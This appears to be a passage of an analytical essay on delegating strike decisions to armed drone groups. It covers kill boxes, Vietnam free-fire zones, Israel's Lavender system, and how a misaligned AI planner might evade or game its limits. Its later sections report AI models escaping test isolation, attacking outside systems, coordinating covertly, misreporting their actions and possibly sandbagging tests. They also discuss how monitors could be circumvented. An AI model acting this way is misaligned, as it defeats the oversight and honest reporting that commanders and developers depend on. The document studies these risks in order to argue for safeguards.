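A launcher travelling at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 3.3 km of where it was last seen after five minutes, an area of about 35 km². That area grows to about 314 km² after 15 minutes and more than 1,200 km² after half an hour. Roads and terrain make the real figures smaller, but the search area still grows much faster than the delay. If approval takes 15 minutes, staff can try to speed it up, draw a much larger box, or let the drones attack any launcher they find.

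Approving strikes faster usually means letting someone more junior decide. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, an August 2026 paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends more delegation so that forces can strike quickly and on a large scale. The paper predicts that in a large war, mid-level or even junior commanders will authorise most strikes, especially on targets of opportunity, according to the UK Defence Journal. It also predicts that some of these commanders will cause significant civilian harm, and says ministers will have to accept more risk or define more exactly what their forces may attack.

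That second option favours tight limits, because a minister can delegate more decisions if the area and the permitted targets are clear. But the paper is about delegating to officers, and delegating to a drone group removes the officer's judgement as well as the delay.

### Too few people

Military planners anticipated this problem before the current wars. In a 2021 book, an Israeli officer writing as "Brigadier General Y.S." proposed a machine to overcome the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. An investigation excerpted in AllSides' *‘Lavender’* (2024) identified him as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit.

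The number of people a force needs to check targets depends heavily on how much checking it thinks each one requires. RUSI mentions a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. Checking them all would take 63 people on eight-hour shifts at ten minutes per target, or 1,500 people at four hours per target. Approving a category of targets saves most of this work, because staff study one description instead of thousands of objects.

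Haste can also make a target list less reliable without making it broader. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, killing at least 157 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the military site next door, but a wall had separated them for at least nine years.

*Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, quotes a Bloomberg investigation based on unnamed officials. The officials said staff had reassessed and approved more than a thousand potential targets within days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts. Some staff had expected the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, to flag out-of-date intelligence. The Pentagon had not published its own findings more than six months after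 the bombing, so the claim that haste contributed rests on the officials' account. If they are right, a geofence around the listed building would not have prevented the bombing, because the mistake was in the target list.

### An enemy with fewer limits

Philip Breedlove, a former commander of NATO forces in Europe, told The Cipher Brief that China, Russia and North Korea would not care about collateral damage from autonomous weapons, and he doubted that they would keep to any agreement on limits. The UK Defence Journal reports that some of the British practitioners RUSI interviewed questioned the need for rigorous legal and ethical safeguards, on the grounds that safeguards slow their own side while the enemy ignores them.

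An enemy's disregard for civilians only makes restraint look like a disadvantage. Unlike the other pressures, it doesn't make the enemy's launchers harder to find. The attacker also still has a duty to protect civilians. Breedlove expected Western forces to build more sophisticated weapons that could better judge when *not* to strike, and did not conclude that they should copy their opponents. But he warned that such weapons are poor at noticing a school bus about to pass the target.

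### Free-fire zones in Vietnam

During the Vietnam War, American and South Vietnamese forces designated parts of South Vietnam as free-fire zones. South Vietnamese officials approved each zone in advance, and American commanders could then fire into it without asking for clearance each time. Formally, this was like opening a kill box, because it removed a duty to coordinate but did not make civilians lawful targets. The US military later renamed them "specified strike zones", partly because the old name suggested troops could shoot at anyone.

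In practice, troops often treated anyone there as hostile. The authorities had told civilians to leave or had removed them by force, so troops could easily assume that whoever remained was the enemy. But many people stayed, or came back to their fields. In Operation Cedar Falls, in January 1967, troops removed about 6,000 villagers from an area north of Saigon. Bernard Rogers, an American general, flew over part of it two days after the operation ended. He later wrote that he had seen many people who appeared to be Viet Cong, walking about or riding bicycles, but returning farmers could have looked much the same from a helicopter.

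Historians have documented the zones and the removals well, but nobody knows how many civilians died there, partly because units often counted the dead as enemy fighters. The main lesson for drone groups is that an assumption about an area can quickly go out of date. A group that may attack anything in a box relies on the same assumption. Soldiers in Vietnam could at least notice a child and hold fire, though they did not always do so.

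### Israel's Lavender system

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100, according to Fortune (2024), and its list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people at one point. Early in the war, officers had "sweeping approval" to adopt the lists without checking the underlying intelligence, according to an extract in Longreads (2024). One source said officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm that the target was a man.

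The sources said the army knew that Lavender was only about 90 per cent accurate. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. A check that only confirms a target is a man would miss nearly all such errors among men.

According to SiliconANGLE (2024), another source said he was allowed to kill 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on a low-ranked target. This would be a preset ceiling for a category of target. Schmitt and Thurnher had suggested such ceilings for autonomous weapons, but their figure was far lower, at one civilian for a tank.

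The IDF denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. They could both be true about how long the checks took, because the IDF described what its rules require and the sources described what officers did. Both sides agree that a system combined intelligence about individuals and that people took part before a strike. They dispute whether the output served as a target list and how carefully people checked it. The sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify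 their accounts. The Guardian spoke to the same people, so its report is not fully independent confirmation.

An Israeli intelligence office reportedly called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all", according to The Conversation. Whether it was feasible depends on how fast the army wanted to strike. At 20 seconds per name, one person working full-time could review 37,000 names in about five weeks. At an hour per name, 100 analysts would need a little over nine weeks.

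If the sources are right, a person approved every target in the Lavender case, but the approval established very little. The same could happen when an officer approves a target set before a drone group takes off. Lavender was not itself a drone group, and +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* points out that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons.

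### American and British plans

Current plans would put many more drones and much faster targeting systems into service. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the command on 30 September to speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons across the armed forces. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it. A memo from the team's leaders, dated 30 November, set three early deadlines:

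- by 4 December, send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services to create careers in robotics
- by 31 December, consult Congress on the command's proposed powers over purchasing and other matters
- by 7 January 2027, nominate a commander.

Vincent writes that the command needs legislation but that, according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The memo gives the command the mission of supplying large numbers of cost-effective uncrewed weapons and "winning the cost exchange". It does not set or loosen any limit on targets, areas or time. Thousands of cheap drones will probably worsen the shortage of supervisors, but that is not evidence that the Pentagon has decided to do without supervisors.

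Britain's plans deal more directly with targeting. Its Digital Targeting Web, announced in May 2025, is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. Richard Barrons, a retired general who helped write the defence review behind it, told MPs that the web would support decisions by ranking targets and allocating them to weapons. The army's part is Project Asgard, which it tested as a prototype in Estonia in 2025, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office.

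One of the web's principles is that legal, ethical and security checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". The RUSI authors reply that safeguards are extra steps, which inherently slow a process down. They are right about any single check, but doing some of the legal work before a mission can shorten the decision during it, which is what approved limits are meant to do.

The British government says it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. But in the summer of 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested that exceptional circumstances might require removing people from targeting decisions, according to Barrientos in *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention*. British policy, as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement". A minister could argue that very little involvement is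 appropriate under heavy jamming. Drone Wars UK told Computer Weekly that the Ministry of Defence's assurances were "vague to the point of meaninglessness".

Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticised the plans on 13 November over human control, civilian casualties and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to tell whether a larger box or a broader category had led to more deaths. The plans may also be delayed or scaled back. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain’s Digital Targeting Web* questions the delivery targets, citing organisational complexity, funding problems and a lack of ways to measure results.

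### Reasons to keep the limits tight

NATO's plan for its eastern border addresses the shortage of drone operators but leaves the decision to strike with people. The Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative would place sensors and drones along 3,500 kilometres facing Russia and Belarus. According to TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*, AI would handle routine work such as hovering and watching, while a person would have the final say on each strike. Ben Schiff, the American major who manages the data network, said people would decide what a drone does but would not need to fly it, "because we don't have a million pilots".

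This plan shows that a force can save pilots without letting drones choose their own targets. But it was made outside combat, and NATO will probably find it easier to keep contact with drones along its own border than with a group deep in enemy territory. TechRadar's account does not mention a lost-link rule.

Friendly fire is another reason for caution. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that an American strike in Somalia in September 2016 killed up to 22 friendly fighters. Nothing suggests that AI caused it, and a person's approval evidently did not prevent it. Doubling each side of a drone group's kill box quadruples its area, leaving less room for friendly troops to move and more ground where somebody might fail to warn them. The RUSI paper also warns that allied forces' targeting systems, if unconnected, could classify the same object differently or strike it twice with scarce and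 expensive weapons.

A force short of weapons has good reason to avoid wasting them. In the crowded box, about five of the eight strikes hit the wrong vehicle. A narrower category or a smaller box could save some of those weapons for real launchers. But a shortage can also put civilians in more danger, if the force saves its precision weapons for important targets and uses less accurate ones on the rest. One of the Lavender sources said the army didn't want to "waste expensive bombs on unimportant people".

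Politics can also favour tighter limits. A British defence official told RUSI that damage from a strike appears on social media at once and leads to demands that ministers answer for it. The RUSI paper expects this to lower the risk ministers will tolerate, just when fighting requires more delegation. It also notes that the campaigns in Gaza and Iran were historic in speed and scale, but neither can yet be considered a strategic victory.

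Ukraine has faced jamming, moving targets, a shortage of soldiers and an enemy that attacks civilians. It has apparently still kept its ban on fully autonomous targeting of people, despite the reported test near Bakhmut.

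## Would the limits hold if the AI planner had goals its commanders did not intend?

Most safeguards on a drone group are designed to handle errors, such as software mistaking a tractor for a launcher or a drone misjudging its position. Engineers can estimate how often these errors occur and set margins to match. A misaligned planner is planning software that pursues goals its users did not intend, possibly very competently. Because it consistently favours whatever serves its own goals, margins set for errors may be too small.

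Such a planner raises three separate questions:

- Can it act outside the approved limits?
- Can it do harm while staying inside them?
- Can it influence the people who set the next limits, through what it reports and recommends?

The approved limits can stop an AI planner from acting outside them, but only if something other than the planner enforces them. They limit how much harm the planner can do inside them but don't prevent it, and they do nothing about its influence on people.

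### How a planner could acquire the wrong goal

Software can develop a bad goal without anyone programming it on purpose. Developers often train software by giving it a score, and the software may find ways to raise the score that they didn't intend. AI researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known example from about a decade ago, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

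A drone planner could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose its developers scored it on the number of matching vehicles it destroyed. In the crowded version of the invented mission, about five of the eight strikes already hit the wrong vehicle. Launchers may have guards and lorries usually don't, so a planner that had learned to prefer easy targets could use all eight strikes on lorries, even with recognition software no worse than before.

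### AI models that exceeded their authority in 2026

The best recent evidence comes from general AI models, which write code and use computers, rather than from weapons. In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped a test environment meant to cut them off from the internet. They broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Their task was to attack only the software in the exercise, which makes the test loosely comparable to a mission in which drones may attack only certain targets.

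Some of the tasks may have been impossible, as OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents (separate running copies of the models) discussed on an improvised message board. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they used the board to share discoveries and divide up the work. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued. In many cases the agents had found the right answer days earlier and kept going because they wrongly expected the scoring software to check how they had found it.

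Other developers have reported similar trouble. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. She cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, but the Commission confirms only that it is assessing their replies to its questions. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

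In September, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). According to Zeff's Wall Street Journal article, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had done. A drone planner that behaved this way might go outside its limits, and commanders might not be able to trust its account of the mission.

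Developers can reduce this behaviour. OpenAI built a new test after the July break-in and reported results for two models in *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the public version's safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

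That is a large improvement, but GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse than its predecessor, so a good result for one version of a planner may not carry over to the next. Even a model that passed all of 100 test cases could have a true failure rate as high as about 3 per cent, which would mean about six failures in 200 missions.

These incidents are limited evidence of how armed drones would behave. OpenAI ran the July tests with reduced safeguards, and its agents had days to work and a great deal of computing power, while software on a small drone has 45 minutes and a cheap processor. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia exploded near the petrol station where its operators had sent it, and nothing in the published evidence suggests that it exceeded a limit they had set. Rebecca Gordon's opinion essay *It’s Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) nevertheless uses it as an example in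 arguing that armed AI agents in Ukraine are already escaping the constraints that armies place on them.

### Acting outside the limits

The strongest argument for relying on limits is that a separate monitor can check position, time and weapons released without depending on the planner's motives. A lock that prevents weapons release outside the box works whether the planner sent the drone there by mistake or in pursuit of some other goal.

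The monitor has to be separate from the planner, though. OpenAI had isolated its agents from the internet but let them use an internal service for installing software, and the isolation failed through that service. A drone's monitor also needs some connections, for example to receive the boundaries of the box before launch. Engineers would have to ensure that the planner could not use any of these connections to change what the monitor enforces. If the fence is only a setting in the planner's own software, it may work well against navigation errors but give little protection against a misaligned planner.

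The cap on strikes has a similar weakness if the planning software keeps the group's shared count. If the eight strikes are assigned to particular drones before launch, and a hardware lock prevents the others from striking, the cap no longer depends on the planner's count.

Hardware can enforce limits on targets only in some cases. For a list of bridges at known coordinates, a position check can confine strikes to a small circle around each one. If the commander has approved the category "air-defence vehicle", a position check cannot distinguish a launcher from a tractor and will allow a strike on either inside the box. A misaligned planner could therefore do much more harm under a category than under a list of fixed objects, even with identical limits on area, time and number.

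### Doing harm inside the limits

A small box limits the harm one mission can do, whatever the planner's goal. The number of weapons limits it too, since eight drones with one weapon each can make at most eight strikes. Before launch, staff can also search a 40 km² box, though hardly a whole province, for the worst things a drone could hit, such as a fuel depot or a crowded shelter, and move the box if they find one.

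However, the bound is much looser than the estimate of errors. The estimate assumed the drones examine each vehicle once, but a planner rewarded for finding matches could keep sending them back to the same look-alikes until more of them matched. The cap of eight is the only firm guarantee left when the drones have no link to a supervisor.

A planner can also do harm even if it hits only the right vehicles. It might strike a launcher parked beside a clinic when waiting ten minutes would have spared the people inside, or use up its weapons on launchers that no longer threaten anyone. The approved limits don't record the purpose of the attack, so a monitor can't detect that the planner is pursuing a different one.

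### One model planning many missions

The bound weakens when an armed force uses the same model to plan many missions. The table applies the quiet version of the invented mission to larger numbers, with a separate box each time:

| Missions | Total area | Expected false matches, if errors are independent | Most strikes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 km² | 0.55 | 8 |
| 10 | 400 km² | 5.5 | 80 |
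| 200 | 8,000 km² | 110 | 1,600 |

If errors were independent, the total over 200 missions would usually fall between about 90 and 130, and staff could plan for that. The same misaligned goal would be present in every mission, so the total could be far higher. The only limit would be 1,600 strikes, which nobody approved as a single decision.

The harm might also be hard to notice. If one mission leaves a launcher standing, it looks like bad luck. If the planner leaves the launchers along one road standing every night, someone has to compare missions to see the pattern, and each commander may know only about their own.

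Goals may also carry over between separate missions. OpenAI's agents had different tasks, but they left notes that let others continue their work. When engineers rebuilt the service that held the notes, the rebuild also wiped the message board, but the agents set up another within days. OpenAI also found that agents sometimes took on goals that other agents passed to them. Drone groups are designed to share information, and a planner that stores data from one mission for the next could carry a bad goal forward with it.

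The longer people take to notice, the more harm builds up. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. (An OpenAI team had seen signs of the message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what it meant.) At ten missions a day, a drone force could make up to 640 strikes in eight days. Each approved limit applies to one mission, so none caps the total across missions. A commander could add such a cap, for instance by requiring an independent review after every 40 strikes.

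### Influencing the next limits

After a mission, staff want to know what the drones hit, what they missed and why. If the group had no link to its operators, the planner's report may be most of their evidence. The planner may also recommend the next box, time window and target category, so a monitor could perfectly enforce limits that the planner itself suggested.

A planner scored on destroyed launchers might learn, without any elaborate plot, to blame its failures on the boundary, because a larger box would raise its score. Its advice to widen the box would sound reasonable, since jamming and moving targets can also be legitimate reasons to do so. If staff enlarged a 40 km² box by 10% after each mission, it would cover about 269 km² after twenty missions, although no single increase would have looked dramatic.

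Software also influences the people who set limits through how it performs in tests. Gordon recounts that Israel's army, which disputes Lavender's role, approved the software after checking a random sample. Such a check is useful only if the software performs the same way when nobody is checking.

OpenAI can't be sure that its own model does its best in tests. Its researchers found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The newsletter Transformer quotes the company's admission that if the model tried to "sandbag covertly", or deliberately underperform in tests, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, said he was very worried that this was already happening on safety-related tasks. The company's admission concerns what it could detect and is not evidence that the model is sandbagging. The same limitation would still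 be a problem for weapons testers, because American policy relies on testing to provide "sufficient confidence" in autonomous weapons.

Some ordinary precautions would help. Staff could inspect the area with a different drone afterwards, as the pilots near Bakhmut did, and take the strike count from the monitor's log instead of the planner's report. They could also write down their own choice of box before reading the planner's. These checks take people and time, which are probably scarce in a force that hands its planning to software.

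### Drones with narrow software

Many drone groups probably have no unintended goals, because their software only recognises vehicles, assigns drones and steers them. Nothing in Scaleout's account of the Swedish trial suggests that its program could reason about its operators or future missions, so there is little reason to expect it to tamper with a monitor or distort a report.

Narrow software can still do harm inside the limits. The boat-racing program was narrow, and it did what its score rewarded without any plan to deceive anyone. A drone group with a badly chosen score could similarly waste its strikes on easy targets, and from outside this might look much like a recognition error. Drones in the Swarm Forge trial proposed attacking white pickups, most likely because of earlier training, but observers could not have told from the proposals alone whether the cause was a bad habit or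 a bad goal.

A force could also combine simple drones with a general model on a server that plans their missions and writes the reports. The drones would be no more capable, and their weapon locks would work just as well. But the planner would have more time and computing power than anything on board the drones, and it would regularly communicate with the officers who draw the next kill box.
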